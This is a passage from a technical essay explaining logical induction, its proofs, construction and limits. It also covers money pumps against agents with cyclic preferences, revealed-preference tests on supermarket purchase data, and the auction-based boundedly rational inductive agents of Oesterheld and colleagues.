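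The actual proof has to make the orders continuous. The trader buys nothing at $0.45 or above and brings its holding up to a full ticket at $0.40 or below. In between it buys part of what it lacks, for instance half at $0.425. It sells in the same gradual way between $0.55 and $0.60. Every purchase is then at least $0.05 below $0.50 and every sale at least $0.05 above it, which gives

cash ≥ 0.05 × (tickets bought and sold so far) − 0.50 × (tickets now held).

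The trader never holds more than one ticket, so its cash never falls below −$0.50. Each full swing adds two tickets to the running total, one bought and one sold, and so guarantees at least another $0.10.

The cap of one ticket is essential. Suppose a trader buys ten tickets at $0.40 before the first rise, a hundred before the second and a thousand before the third. It makes $2 on the first batch and $20 on the second, but after buying the third it is down $378 if A is false. If the batches keep growing, its worst plausible loss grows too, so it doesn't meet the definition of exploitation.

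The same argument works for any two prices, because the class includes a trader for every pair of thresholds. It also works for sentences that nobody can ever prove or disprove. But the argument doesn't limit how long a price may take to settle. A logical inductor's price for A could swing a million times before settling, and the inductor would lose $200,000 to the trader in the table.

### What the limiting prices look like

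The prices also become coherent in the limit. Suppose the axioms prove that A and B can't both be true, but the prices settle at $0.30 for A, $0.40 for B and $0.60 for "A or B". A trader waits until the proof is on the list and the prices are close to their final values. It then sells one ticket on A and one on B each day for a total of $0.70, and buys one on "A or B" for $0.60. The payoffs cancel in every plausible world, so it gains about $0.10 a day forever. Similarly, if a theorem's price settled at $0.95, a trader that started buying one ticket every day once the proof appeared would gain about $0.05 a day.

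These traders need to start on the right day, and no general method can find that day. But the class contains a copy of the trader for every possible starting day, and only one copy has to start at the right time.

If the axioms can neither prove nor disprove A, its price can't approach $0 or $1. Suppose it did approach $0. A trader could buy one ticket for at most $0.50, a second for at most $0.25, a third for at most $0.125 and so on, and never spend more than $1 in total. Some plausible world always makes A true, and in that world the trader's holdings grow without limit. The trader's gain isn't sure, because it loses its money in the worlds where A is false. It still counts as an exploiter because the definition requires unlimited net worth in only one plausible world at a time. The criterion therefore also rules out agents that sell unlimited prizes for a limited sum, even though a ban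 on sure losses would allow them.

Logical induction lacks one desirable property: the price of a true general claim doesn't always go to $1, even when the axioms prove every instance. Suppose a program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but the axioms can't prove this in general. They can prove it for each input, because someone could run the program and record the steps. The price of the claim about each input goes to $1, but the price of the general claim settles somewhere below $1, since the axioms never refute its negation. Garrabrant and colleagues cite a 2013 proof by Sawin and Demski that no computable method can do better on all such claims if it also avoids extreme prices for undecidable sentences and satisfies even a weak form of coherence.

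### Learning patterns before the proofs arrive

An agent can easily give every theorem, and nothing else, a price of $1 in the limit by pricing every sentence at $0 and raising the price to $1 when a proof appears. This method isn't enough for a logical inductor, because traders can profit from patterns among sentences that are still unproved.

For a program that outputs only 0, 1 or 2, the nth sentence in a series could be "On input n, this program outputs 0, 1 or 2." Writing that sentence takes very little time, though running the program on input n may take centuries. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches $1 as n grows. They prove the same for every efficiently computable series of theorems, however long the individual proofs are. They compare the agent to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who starts to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's new unproved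 claims after checking enough of the earlier ones.

If the prices failed to approach $1, they would be below some fixed level, such as $0.90, on infinitely many days. A trader could buy a ticket on one of those days, wait for the proof, gain at least $0.10 and start again. It never holds more than one unproved ticket, so it risks less than $1.

This trader may wait a very long time to collect. If the proof of the nth sentence appears on day 10ⁿ, a trader that buys on day 1 can collect on day 10. If it buys again that day, it must wait until day 10 billion. Garrabrant and colleagues note that a cleverer trader would profit faster, but the theorem gives no date by which the prices must be right.

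Traders can also enforce relations between sentences whose truth values remain unknown. For each input, exactly one of "the output is 0", "the output is 1" and "the output is 2" is true. If the three prices on some day are $0.30, $0.40 and $0.36, a trader can sell one ticket on each sentence for a total of $1.06, eventually owe $1, and gain $0.06. So the three prices for input n must add up to nearly $1 by day n, for all large n. More generally, a logical inductor's prices eventually come close to satisfying any linear inequality that holds among the truth values of a few sentences, if an efficient program can write out the inequality for each n. For an endless sequence of triples like A, B and C in the earlier example, the prices of the three "differ" tickets would eventually add up to no more than about $2.

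Logical induction doesn't protect the agent against Dutch books that take a long search to find. If the tickets in the book follow no pattern that a polynomial-time program can generate by day n, the theorem doesn't constrain the prices on that day.

It is debatable how much ordinary mathematical judgement these theorems cover. In the comments on Yuan's essay, the philosopher David Corfield objected that mathematicians' confidence in conjectures relies heavily on analogy. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a co-author of the 2016 paper, replied that a logical inductor learns any analogy that an efficient program can write out as two matching series of sentences. If the paired sentences usually share a truth value, their prices will converge, except where some better predictor separates them. The mathematician Mike Shulman doubted that many real analogies take this form. Benson-Tilsen answered that if mathematicians'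 creative leaps yield accurate predictions by some procedure, a polynomial-time trader could presumably use the same procedure and force the prices to be at least as accurate. This argument requires the procedure to be efficient, which nobody has shown.

### Calibration when answers come late

Suppose the price of the nth sentence is close to $0.80 on infinitely many days, but only 70% of those sentences are true. A trader that sells a ticket each time gets about $0.80 and pays out $0.70 on average. Since answers can come late, the proof uses a series of small traders that each place a limited total stake and earn at least a fixed return on it. A market that kept offering such returns would be exploitable. So if the share of true sentences settles, it settles at about 80%.

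The share of true sentences may never settle. Garrabrant and colleagues give an example in which sentences come in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. All the sentences in a cluster are identical, and each states that a particular, extremely remote digit of π is even. An agent that can't compute these digits should price every sentence at $0.50. But if the fourth cluster is true, at least 90% of the sentences so far are true, because that cluster has 1,000 sentences and the first three have only 111 between them. If the fifth is false, the share drops to 10% or less. The agent will look badly miscalibrated most of the time, even though its prices are reasonable. For sequences like this, the theorem guarantees only that the share keeps returning close to the price.

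The guarantee is stronger if a polynomial-time program can work out each answer before the agent has to price the next sentence. The average error then converges to zero. The proof uses a trader that stakes a fixed share of its capital on each sentence and closes the bet when the answer is available. This trader can't lose more than it started with, and a lasting bias in the prices would make its capital grow without limit.

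Both results apply to any infinite set of days that an efficient program can select using the prices so far, including "days with a price near $0.80". Multicalibration has a similar requirement for groups of patients. The selection may count some days only in part, because the traders' orders have to be continuous.

### Frequencies for sequences that look random

Suppose the nth sentence says that a certain digit of π is a 7, and the digit's position grows so fast with n that nobody can compute the digit in time. A logical inductor's price for the nth sentence approaches $0.10 as n grows, provided the digits are unpredictable to the traders.

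Garrabrant and colleagues define this unpredictability much as von Mises defined randomness. The share of true sentences must approach the same number, here 10%, in every infinite subsequence that an efficient program can select using the prices so far. Ville's objection to von Mises has little effect here, because a trader whose winnings grow ever more slowly per bet can force the agent to adjust its prices, but the adjustments shrink to zero and the prices still converge to $0.10.

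If the price kept falling back to $0.06, a trader could buy one ticket each time and never hold more than one unresolved ticket. About one ticket in ten would pay out, for an average gain of $0.04 per ticket. A weaker version of the definition applies only to selections in which each answer arrives before the next bet. It also covers the clusters, so their prices converge to $0.50 if the digits are unpredictable.

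The trader needs to know when a ticket is no longer open, which could be hard because the day's list may settle a sentence only in combination with many others. Checking this can mean searching an enormous number of truth assignments. On day n, the trader gives the search at most n steps and treats the ticket as still open if the search doesn't finish. The search will finish on some later day. The definition of exploitation has no deadline, so a slow trader can wait for the result of any computation.

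### What a smaller class of traders would change

Garrabrant and colleagues say that their framework would work just as well with traders limited to linear time, but that the resulting prices would lack some of these properties. Readers can tell from the proofs which ones.

Coherence in the limit hardly depends on the traders' speed. After the right day, the trader places the same order every day, and writing that order takes little longer than writing the number of the day. The convergence trader needs somewhat more time, because its order depends on its holdings, which depend on all the earlier prices. Its order for day n consists of about n copies of the same three formulas, so a limit of n² steps would be ample. The trader that buys ever-cheaper tickets on an undecidable sentence takes about n³ × log n steps in the published proof, but it could write far less by acting only on days 2,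 4, 8, 16 and so on, because a price that approaches $0 eventually stays low.

A smaller class of traders would mainly delay the learning of patterns. Suppose a program needs about n³ steps to write the nth sentence in a series of theorems. A linear-time trader can't do this by day n, but it can by about day n³, so the prices would have to be right by then. With polynomial-time traders, it makes little difference whether one checks the nth price on day n or much earlier, because the theorem also applies to the series of every second sentence, or of those numbered 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. These series are efficiently computable too. Under a fixed limit such as n² steps, they might not be, since writing sentences from further along the original series can take more steps than the limit allows.

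For any series of sentences that the smaller class can write out, prices would still be calibrated when days are grouped by price alone, since the trader only has to read the price. But fewer traders could pick out other special groups of days, so prices could be biased on more of those groups.

The theorem about random-looking sequences would still hold with a smaller class, but more sequences would look random because there would be fewer ways to select sentences. These would include some that a polynomial-time program can predict perfectly. An agent that only has to withstand linear-time traders could price every ticket on such a sequence at $0.10 forever, and a polynomial-time trader could then buy each winning ticket for a $0.90 profit.

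## How a logical inductor is built, and what it can lose before the limit

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist by describing an algorithm that produces one. Each day, the algorithm simulates a growing number of traders and sets prices at which they can together make almost nothing. As in defensive forecasting, the agent sees the bets before it sets a price, but here it must price many logically related tickets at once.

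### Combining all traders into one firm

The algorithm needs a list of every polynomial-time trader. No general test can identify them, as with the bettors on random sequences, so the algorithm lists every pair of a program and a polynomial. On day n, it runs the program for as many steps as the polynomial allows, and the trader places no order if the program hasn't produced a valid one by then. Each pair therefore acts as a polynomial-time trader, and the list includes every such trader. Trader k joins on day k. Missing the earlier days can cost it only a finite sum, so a trader that exploits the prices still does so if it joins late.

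Some traders on the list would run up unlimited debts, and their losses could offset another trader's winnings, so the algorithm imposes budgets. A trader with a budget of $5 trades freely until it places an order that would leave it $5 or more down in some plausible world. The algorithm shrinks that order if necessary to limit the possible loss to $5, then bars the trader permanently. By definition, a trader that exploits the prices has bounded losses, so a large enough budget never affects it. Nobody can tell in advance how large that budget must be, so the algorithm includes copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3, and so on.

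The "trading firm" multiplies the orders of trader k's copy with budget b by 2^(−k−b), then adds up the orders of all the copies. A program can calculate this infinite sum because only n traders have joined by day n, and a trader's copies all place the same order if their budgets exceed anything the trader could have lost so far. The weights also limit the firm's losses to $2 in total, since the copy of trader k with budget b adds at most b × 2^(−k−b) dollars to them.

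If any copy's winnings grow without limit, so do the firm's, because the firm receives a fixed fraction of those winnings and loses at most $2 on everything else. Therefore, if the firm can't exploit the prices, no polynomial-time trader can.

### Finding prices at which the firm cannot gain

With a single ticket, the algorithm could find the right price by repeatedly halving an interval. With several, a change in one price can change the firm's orders for all the others. Suppose a ticket on A costs p dollars and a ticket on B costs q dollars. One trader in the firm expects A and B to have the same truth value, and buys q − p tickets on A. Another expects exactly one of them to be true, and buys 1 − p − q tickets on B. (Negative numbers are sales.) At least one of these traders will trade unless both prices are $0.50.

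Garrabrant and colleagues handle any number of tickets with a rule for adjusting prices. It raises each price by the number of tickets the firm would buy, or lowers it by the number the firm would sell, without going above $1 or below $0. The orders vary continuously with the prices, so the adjusted prices do too. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous rule of this kind leaves at least one list of prices unchanged. At those prices, the firm buys tickets only at $1 and sells them only at $0, so it can't gain in any world.

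The theorem gives no method for finding the list, and some of its prices may be irrational numbers. The algorithm therefore tries lists of fractions one after another until it finds one at which the firm can gain at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n in any world. Such a list exists because the firm's possible gain changes only slightly near the fixed point. The firm's gains over all days add up to less than $1.

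In *Existence Proof of Logical Inductor*, Fletcher (2017) calls these the trader's "fair prices" and says that on day n the trader buys only at prices within 2^(−n) of $1. The actual condition is looser. On day 10, when the limit is about a tenth of a cent, the firm could still buy a thousandth of a ticket at $0.50.

The search for prices checks every combination of truth values, including those that the list of proofs has already ruled out. Proofs affect prices only through the traders' budgets and anything the traders work out for themselves. Suppose a trader with a $1 budget pays $0.60 for a ticket. Until a proof or disproof appears, the trader counts as $0.60 down and can risk another $0.40. If a proof appears, it is $0.40 up in every plausible world and can risk $1.40. If a disproof appears, it stays $0.60 down. Traders that keep betting on false patterns use up their budgets and drop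 out, while those that find real patterns can keep trading.

The algorithm also doesn't need the meanings of the sentences. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that it could receive its proofs as statements about numbered sentences, such as "#92305 or #19666 is true".

### Why a time limit on traders is not enough

Brouwer's theorem requires continuous orders, and the agent does need some restriction of this kind, as a simple example shows. For each day n, there is a sentence that, like Dawid's weather, turns out true exactly when its own price on day n is below $0.50. (Gödel's method for writing self-referential sentences works here because the agent's prices come from a program and arithmetic can describe programs.) A trader that buys one ticket when the price is below $0.50 and sells one otherwise gains at least $0.50.

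Running the agent's program reveals the price, so an answer always arrives eventually. The trader waits for each answer before it bets again, so it never risks more than $1 and would exploit any agent.

The ban on discontinuous orders excludes this trader. A stricter time limit would not, because comparing a price with $0.50 takes almost no computing. A permitted trader has to switch gradually between buying and selling as the price changes, so the agent can set a price at which the trader does neither.

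Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor's prices for such sentences approach the threshold stated in each sentence. If each sentence is true exactly when its own price is below $0.80, the price approaches $0.80, and the share of true sentences keeps returning to about 80%. They compare this to a person whose friend has a brain scanner and asks, "Will you give this claim a probability below 80% at 10 a.m. tomorrow?" If the person becomes confident that the claim is true, it becomes false, and if they become confident that it is false, it becomes true. Their probability ends up so close to 80% that they can't tell whether the scanner will show a number above or below it.

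Real counterparties' trades don't have to vary continuously with price. One who can read the posted price to the last digit would buy whenever it is just under $0.80 and sell otherwise, gaining at least $0.20 each time. So a logical inductor is safe from polynomial-time traders only if they see its prices to limited precision. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest an alternative, which is to hide the prices and let traders draw random answers, each "true" with a probability equal to the price. For sentences whose truth doesn't depend on the agent's prices, continuity matters much less, because a trader can switch from buying to selling over a very narrow range of prices.

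### The cost of computing the prices

Garrabrant and colleagues give no running time for their algorithm. They call the running time "underspecified", because it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and candidate prices, and elsewhere they call it "abysmal". The algorithm is slow because it checks every combination of truth values for each list of prices it tries. A hundred unrelated sentences have about 10^30 combinations, and there would be more than 10^200 lists even if the algorithm tried only prices in whole cents, which may be too coarse. A cleverer search would help in many cases, but nobody knows a polynomial-time method for finding approximate fixed points in general.

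Even if its search were instant, the algorithm would take more than polynomial time, because as it adds more traders, the time needed to simulate them outgrows every polynomial. Any agent that can withstand all polynomial-time traders must also take more than polynomial time.

An agent with enough time can resist stronger traders without a new algorithm. *Logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes* proves that if a logical inductor posts only its prices for days of the form 2^(2^n) (days 4, 16, 256, 65,536, about 4.3 billion, and so on), those prices are safe even from exponential-time traders. For large n, an exponential-time trader prepares its nth order in fewer than 2^(2^n) steps, so it counts as a fast trader on the original calendar. The agent must compute over four billion days of prices before it can post its fifth list.

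### Losses before the limit

The construction limits how much each trader can win. The firm gains less than $1 in total and loses at most $2 on its other copies, so trader k with budget b can never be more than 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars ahead. This limit is $12 for the first trader with a $1 budget and about $3.2 billion for the twentieth with a $10 budget.

Most of the useful traders come much later than twentieth. If the list runs in order of length, a program of 1,000 bits comes after about 10^301 shorter ones, so it can't join before about day 10^301. A designer could move a few favoured traders to the front or choose different weights. But with infinitely many traders, the weights still have to shrink towards zero, so the limits on the traders' winnings have to grow.

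These limits also give a weak guarantee about prices. Suppose the twentieth trader waits until the proof of a theorem is on the list, then buys one ticket each day the price is below $0.90, and less as the price rises above that. It can't lose, and it gains at least $0.10 each day the price is below $0.90. With a $1 budget, it wins less than about $6.3 million in total, so the price can be below $0.90 on at most about 63 million days after the proof appears.

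The logical induction criterion doesn't guarantee even this much, because it ignores errors on any finite number of days. On any one of those days, an exploiter who may buy unlimited tickets could take everything the agent owns. No finite record of prices can show whether an agent is a logical inductor.

A logical inductor will likely make less extreme errors too, because it may take time to draw even simple conclusions. If it has learned that two quantities are closely linked and then learns the value of one, it may not immediately update its prices for the other. An exploiter who makes the connection first can trade at the old prices.

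There is also no general way to tell when the prices become reliable. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no program can compute, for every theorem and margin of error, a day after which the theorem's price stays within that margin of $1. Such a program could be used to decide whether any given sentence of arithmetic is a theorem, which no program can do. To decide whether a sentence A is a theorem, one would run two searches side by side. The first looks for a proof of A. The second looks for a day, later than the one the program gives for some margin, on which A's price is below $1 by more than that margin. If A is a theorem, only the first search succeeds. If it isn't, its price settles below $1, so the second search succeeds.

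This result applies to every logical inductor, however efficient. It does not rule out deadlines for narrower families of sentences, such as those known to have a proof by a certain day, which is why the figure of 63 million days was possible.

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), Critch, who also co-wrote the 2016 paper, and Krueger write that the theory has a related gap. It provides neither upper bounds on what a bounded reasoner can do nor usable estimates of how much computation the reasoner needs for a given task. They want such bounds partly to help decide how much computing power AI systems should have if people are to keep control of them, and a proof that each trader's winnings are finite does not help with that decision.

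Garrabrant and colleagues sketched a practical version in 2016. It would cover a narrow subject, use only traders that run in constant or linear time, and find roughly stable prices by gradient descent, which improves a solution in small steps. They left open whether such prices would follow logical patterns in practice. This version would not protect against traders outside its list, but a short list would make the limits on winnings much more useful. With 1,000 traders, equal weights and a budget of $1 each, the reasoning above implies that no trader could win more than $2,000, provided the search keeps the firm's total gain below $1.

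### Representing unexploitable prices as a market

The algorithm uses a market of traders to produce unexploitable prices. A converse argument shows that any unexploitable prices could have come from such a market, however the agent arrived at them. In the simplest case, the market has one trader, and the argument adds a second participant that takes the other side of every trade. When the trader buys three tickets, the second participant sells three, so their orders cancel at the agent's prices.

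Without budget limits, this works for any prices, even terrible ones. But the added participant loses whatever the trader wins, so a trader that exploits the prices will eventually bankrupt it. If the trader's winnings are limited, a participant with a large enough budget can keep trading forever. The argument extends to all polynomial-time traders at once, because one participant can take the other side of their combined order. This argument plays the same role for logical inductors as the theorems that represent an agent with orderly preferences as maximizing expected utility.

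In the extension, each trader's share of the market has to be small enough to keep total winnings finite, because infinitely many limited winnings can add up to an unlimited total. Suitable shares always exist, but a program may not be able to find them.

The argument also explains little about how the agent reached its prices. The added participant cancels the other orders at any prices, so the market would also clear at prices other than the agent's. For the market to clear only at the agent's prices, the participant must also buy when a price is below the agent's and sell when it is above. To do this, it must already have the agent's prices, so running this market takes at least as much computation as running the agent.

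## Money pumps against agents that choose under computational limits

Logical induction concerns prices, but many agents choose between houses, jobs or contracts without quoting a price. An exploiter must find a cycle in such an agent's preferences before running a money pump on it.

If the agent always prefers one of any two options to the other, the exploiter needs to look only for cycles of three options. Suppose the agent prefers A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A. The exploiter can ask the agent to compare A with C. If the agent prefers C, then A, B and C form a cycle. If it prefers A, then A, C and D form one. Repeating this kind of comparison shortens any longer cycle to three options, so a long cycle is no harder to exploit than a short one.

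A cycle is much harder to find when there are many options. A computer can check all 499,500 pairs among a thousand options in a moment. But 20 yes-or-no features, such as having a garden or a garage, describe 1,048,576 different houses, which form about 550 billion pairs. With a hundred features, nobody could even list the houses.

An exploiter may know the rule by which the agent compares options and still be unable to find a cycle. Suppose each option is a possible world for some list of sentences, paired with the color red, green or blue. The agent ranks different worlds in a fixed order. Within a world, it prefers red to green and green to blue. It also prefers red to blue, unless the world makes every sentence on the list true, in which case it prefers blue to red. Its preferences contain a cycle exactly when such a world exists, so a fast method for finding cycles would also solve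 the satisfiability problem. An exploiter who does find a cycle can prove it with three comparisons, whereas for Dutch books the short proof that always exists is a proof that a coherent agent is coherent.

### Money pumps in grocery receipts

An exploiter who sees only past choices can't ask for the missing comparisons. Economists routinely infer some of them from purchases. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when another would have cost no more, economists conclude that the shopper likes the first at least as much, and strictly more if the other was cheaper.

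*Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality* (Lanier, Polisson and Quah, 2024) gives an example with two goods, here called apples and pears. In January apples cost $1 and pears $2, and a shopper buys one apple and two pears for $5. In February the prices are reversed, and the shopper buys two apples and one pear, also for $5. Each month, the other month's basket would have cost only $4. An exploiter could sell the shopper the January basket for $5 in January while buying the February basket for $4, then sell the February basket for $5 in February while buying the January basket for $4. It would make $2 and have no fruit left over.

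Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, turn this into a measure. For a cycle of purchases, the money pump index is

Σ pₖ·(xₖ − xₖ₊₁) / Σ pₖ·xₖ,

where xₖ is the kth basket in the cycle, pₖ is the list of prices when the shopper bought it, and the last basket is followed by the first. The top line is the exploiter's profit and the bottom line is what the shopper spent. For the fruit it is $2 out of $10, or 20%.

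Echenique and colleagues applied the index to two years of supermarket food purchases by 494 American households, grouped into 26 four-week periods. At least 396 of the households had a cycle. The typical index was about 6%, or $12.80 on an average monthly food bill of $213. Twenty-six periods allow about 4.4 × 10^25 cycles, so they checked only the 95,225 with two, three or four purchases. Of the 396 households, 395 had a cycle of two purchases, so checking the longer cycles added only one household.

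Even these figures may overstate the shoppers' inconsistency. The data recorded shelf prices, but many shoppers paid less by using coupons. When Echenique and colleagues allowed for price errors as large as the typical variation in coupon discounts, they could not reject the hypothesis that every household was rational. Their test is lenient by design, but they had to cut the assumed error to a fifth of that size before it rejected about 5% of cases. An exploiter could not have simply collected the 6% either, because it would have had to know in advance what each household would buy.

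In a comment in the same journal, Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues (2013) showed that the mean and median of the index over all of a shopper's cycles are hard to compute. Smeulders (2015), in *Testing Theories of Choice Behaviour*, proves this for the mean by turning any network of one-way links into a set of purchases with matching cycles. Two further purchases add a cycle whose index is known, and changing the quantities in it shifts the mean by a known amount divided by the total number of cycles. Anyone who could compute the mean could therefore count the cycles in the network. Counting them is #P-hard, as is pricing bets on a horse race.

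This result does not protect the shopper, because an exploiter wants the most profitable pump and does not need an average. Cherchye and colleagues show that a program can find the cycle with the highest index in polynomial time.

The most profitable single cycle may not be the best plan, though. In another example from Lanier and colleagues, one cycle among four purchases yields $5, but an exploiter who leaves it alone can run two others that yield $4 each. Finding the best plan means deciding which basket to buy in each period. This is a standard matching problem, and linear programming (a fast method for optimizing under linear constraints) solves it easily even for 26 periods, which allow about 4 × 10^26 plans.

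Some of these pumps are weak evidence that the shopper is irrational. Suppose someone buys one apple and one pear at $1 each in November, and two of each at $2 each in December. An exploiter who swapped the baskets would lose $2 in November and gain $4 in December, but the shopper may simply want more fruit at Christmas. Lanier and colleagues therefore also calculate the most an exploiter can make without losing money in any period. Linear programming finds this amount too, and it is zero exactly when a single ranking of baskets explains every purchase.

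### Testing hypotheses about what to choose

Oesterheld and colleagues use the boundedly rational inductive agent, or BRIA, to address how a limited agent should choose when it can't work out which option is best. A search for cycles doesn't answer that question. In each round, the agent faces a finite set of options, picks one, announces an estimate of its reward, and receives a reward between $0 and $1. It never learns what the other options would have paid, and the theory doesn't assume that there is a fact about this.

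A hypothesis is a program that recommends an option in each round and promises a reward. The agent has to meet two conditions, judged against a class of hypotheses, usually all those that run within some time limit.

First, it must not overestimate its rewards on average. For any positive margin, there must be a round after which its average estimate never exceeds its average reward by more than that margin. This condition is easy to satisfy by itself, since an agent can choose badly forever and always estimate $0.

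The second condition rules that out. Suppose a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate in infinitely many rounds. The agent may keep rejecting it only if the agent has also kept testing it, by following its recommendations in an infinite set of rounds, and has found it wanting. The hypothesis's record is the sum of

(reward received − reward promised)

over the test rounds so far. Measured at the rounds when the agent rejects the hypothesis, this record must fall without limit. An agent that always estimates $0 would soon break this rule, because a hypothesis that promises a modest reward and delivers it has a record that never falls.

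Under the two conditions together, reliable promises raise the agent's estimates, and its rewards must keep up with those estimates because it is not allowed to overestimate.

### An auction that produces a BRIA

Oesterheld and colleagues build a BRIA by holding an auction among the hypotheses in every round. Each hypothesis has an account and bids the reward it promises or its whole balance, whichever is smaller. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and announces the winning bid as its estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward. A hypothesis that promises too much therefore loses money whenever it wins, until its balance is too small to outbid the others.

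Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance so that none is permanently excluded. In one version, hypothesis i gets 1/(n × i²) dollars in round n. Each hypothesis's cumulative allowance grows without limit, although the total paid to all hypotheses per round shrinks towards zero.

The agent meets both conditions because of the allowances. No account goes below zero, so the hypotheses together can't have lost more than they received in allowances. Their losses equal the agent's total overestimate, which is at most about $24 after a million rounds.

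As for testing, a hypothesis that keeps promising more than the agent's estimate must win infinitely often. If it stopped winning, its allowances would eventually bring its balance to $1, which is enough to cover any promise, and it would win the next time it promised more than the estimate. Whenever the agent rejects the hypothesis, its balance is below $1 even though its total allowance keeps growing, so it must have lost an ever-growing amount in its tests.

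The auction needs little computation. Only finitely many hypotheses have to take part at any time, and the designer can add new ones as slowly as they like. The agent can therefore run in only slightly more time than the hypotheses, though not within their time limit. A logical inductor has to search for prices at which many orders balance, while this agent only has to find the highest bid.

The agent may still learn extremely slowly. With these allowances, the tenth hypothesis on the list would need about 3 × 10^21 rounds to save $0.50 from allowances alone, though it may get there sooner by winning auctions at low bids. A designer could instead pay allowances of 1/(√n × i²), which would cut the wait to about 660 rounds but raise the limit on the agent's total overestimate after a million rounds from $24 to about $3,300.

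### Distant digits of π against a sure payment

Suppose that in round t an agent can take either the 2^t-th binary digit of π in dollars, which is $0 or $1, or a sure payment that changes from round to round. Oesterheld and colleagues show that a bounded rational inductive agent (BRIA) that can't predict the digits learns to take the digit when the sure payment is below $0.50 and the sure payment when it is above $0.50.

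One hypothesis always recommends the sure payment and promises exactly that amount. Its record is always zero, so the agent can reject it only finitely often. The agent's estimate is therefore at least the sure payment from some round on.

Another hypothesis always recommends the digit and promises $0.49. If the agent can't predict the digits, each test earns this hypothesis about a cent more than it promised, on average. After 10,000 tests its record should be around +$100, give or take $50 or so, and it keeps rising. The agent's estimate must therefore eventually stay at $0.49 or above. The same goes for promises of $0.499, $0.4999 and so on. (A promise of exactly $0.50 would not do, because its record would drift up and down at random and the agent could reject it at the low points.)

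In the long run, then, the agent's estimate is at least $0.50 or the sure payment, whichever is larger, and its average reward has to match its average estimate. If the sure payment alternates between $0.40 and $0.60, the agent must average at least $0.55 per round. It can do this only by taking the digit in nearly all of the $0.40 rounds and the sure payment in nearly all of the $0.60 rounds.

The digits must look random to the agent as well as to the hypotheses, because the agent decides when to run the tests. If the agent could compute the digits, it might test the second hypothesis only when the digit was 0, and so reject a sound promise.

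### An offer that depends on a prediction

In the second example, the agent can take a sure $0.50 or a gamble. The other party can run a copy of the agent's program. The gamble pays $1 if the program takes the $0.50, and nothing otherwise, so an agent that chooses the gamble gets nothing.

Ordinary decision theory breaks down here because a logically omniscient agent would take a different option from the one it knew it would take. If it knew that it would take the $0.50, it would know that the gamble was worth $1, and would take the gamble. If it knew that it would take the gamble, it would know that the gamble was worthless, and would take the $0.50.

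A BRIA avoids this problem because it considers only the rewards it actually receives. If a hypothesis recommends the sure $0.50 and promises a reward of $0.50, the agent always receives that amount when it follows the recommendation. The agent's estimates must therefore reach at least $0.50 and stay there. Since the gamble pays nothing whenever the agent takes it, the agent must take the sure payment in all but a share of rounds that shrinks to zero.

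Many theories of learning instead judge an agent by its regret, the amount by which it would have done better with some other option. A BRIA does badly on this measure, since in nearly every round the gamble it refused would have paid $1. No deterministic agent can do well on it. An agent can keep its regret low by tossing a coin that the other party can't predict, but Oesterheld and colleagues don't think rationality should require randomizing.

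They also show that low regret can be a bad goal. Suppose an agent takes option A with probability p. Option A pays 0.25 + p/2 dollars, and option B pays p/4 dollars more. An agent that always takes A receives $0.75 and has a regret of $0.25, because B would have paid $1. An agent that always takes B has no regret but receives only $0.25.

### Immunity to money extraction

The first hypothesis in each example illustrates a general theorem. Suppose an efficient program can identify an option in every round that is certain to give the agent a reward of at least L if taken. L may change from round to round, as long as an efficient program can calculate it. Then, in the long run, a BRIA's average reward is at least the average of L. The proof uses a hypothesis that recommends this option and promises L. The hypothesis's record can never fall below zero, so the agent's estimates must eventually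 be at least L, and in the long run its average reward must be at least its average estimate.

Oesterheld and colleagues interpret this as immunity to schemes for extracting money. An agent that walks away from a Dutch book or a money pump keeps what it has. If walking away is worth L, a BRIA ends up with at least L on average.

That is a fair description of what happens within a round, but the immunity is limited. One limit is that an agent can do well on average and still lose an unlimited total. Suppose that, in the offer that depends on a prediction, a hypothesis always recommends the gamble and promises $1. The agent's estimates can't stay at $1 when its rewards never exceed $0.50, so the hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate infinitely often. The agent must therefore keep testing it forever, and each test costs $0.50. Every BRIA that covers this hypothesis loses an unlimited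 sum compared with always taking the sure payment. The tests become very rare, however. In the auction with the first allowance rule, and with the safe hypothesis first on the list, the agent gives up at most about $24 out of $500,000 in the first million rounds. Even so, this guarantee is weaker than a logical inductor's.

The agent must also be able to recognize the safe option. Suppose that in each round it can take one of the ten $1 tickets on a distant digit of π. One of them is certain to pay, but if no efficient program can tell which, the theorem guarantees nothing. A companion theorem for payoffs that look random guarantees an average of $0.10.

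The most serious limitation is that a BRIA considers only the current round. Suppose that on odd days it can take $0.60 or $0.50. The next day it has one option, marked with the amount it pays, which is $0.10 if the agent took the $0.60 and $1 if it took the $0.50. An agent that always takes the $0.50 averages $0.75 a day. A BRIA that covers the obvious hypotheses has to take the $0.60 on nearly every odd day, and averages only $0.35. A hypothesis that predicts $0.60 on odd days and the marked amount on even days is always right, so the definition of a BRIA requires the agent's estimates to rise to those levels. An agent that kept taking the $0.50 would then be overestimating its reward, which the definition also forbids.

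An exploiter can use this as a money pump, paying an extra $0.10 on odd days to save $0.90 on even ones. The theorem on guaranteed payoffs holds throughout, since the agent receives at least the $0.60 and the $0.10 it could be sure of. The agent with the three cups of sugar has a similar problem, because each trade looks like an improvement when the agent considers it alone. The theorem rules out such a pump only if the whole series of trades counts as one round, or if each round's reward includes the agent's later losses from that trade.

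### What a BRIA can expect in a game

An opponent in a game is also part of the agent's environment, and may be trying to predict the agent. A player's maximin payoff is the most it can guarantee by picking one action, whatever the opponent does. The theorem on guaranteed payoffs implies that a BRIA receives at least this much on average in the long run against any opponent, however powerful, provided its class of hypotheses includes one that recommends the maximin action and promises the maximin payoff.

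The guarantee can be worth very little. Suppose two players each show heads or tails, and the first wins $1 if the coins match. Whichever side the first player chooses, the second can show the other, so the first player's maximin payoff is $0. A player who tossed the coin in secret would average $0.50 against anyone. But the theory doesn't require a BRIA to randomize, and an opponent who can predict its choices can win every round.

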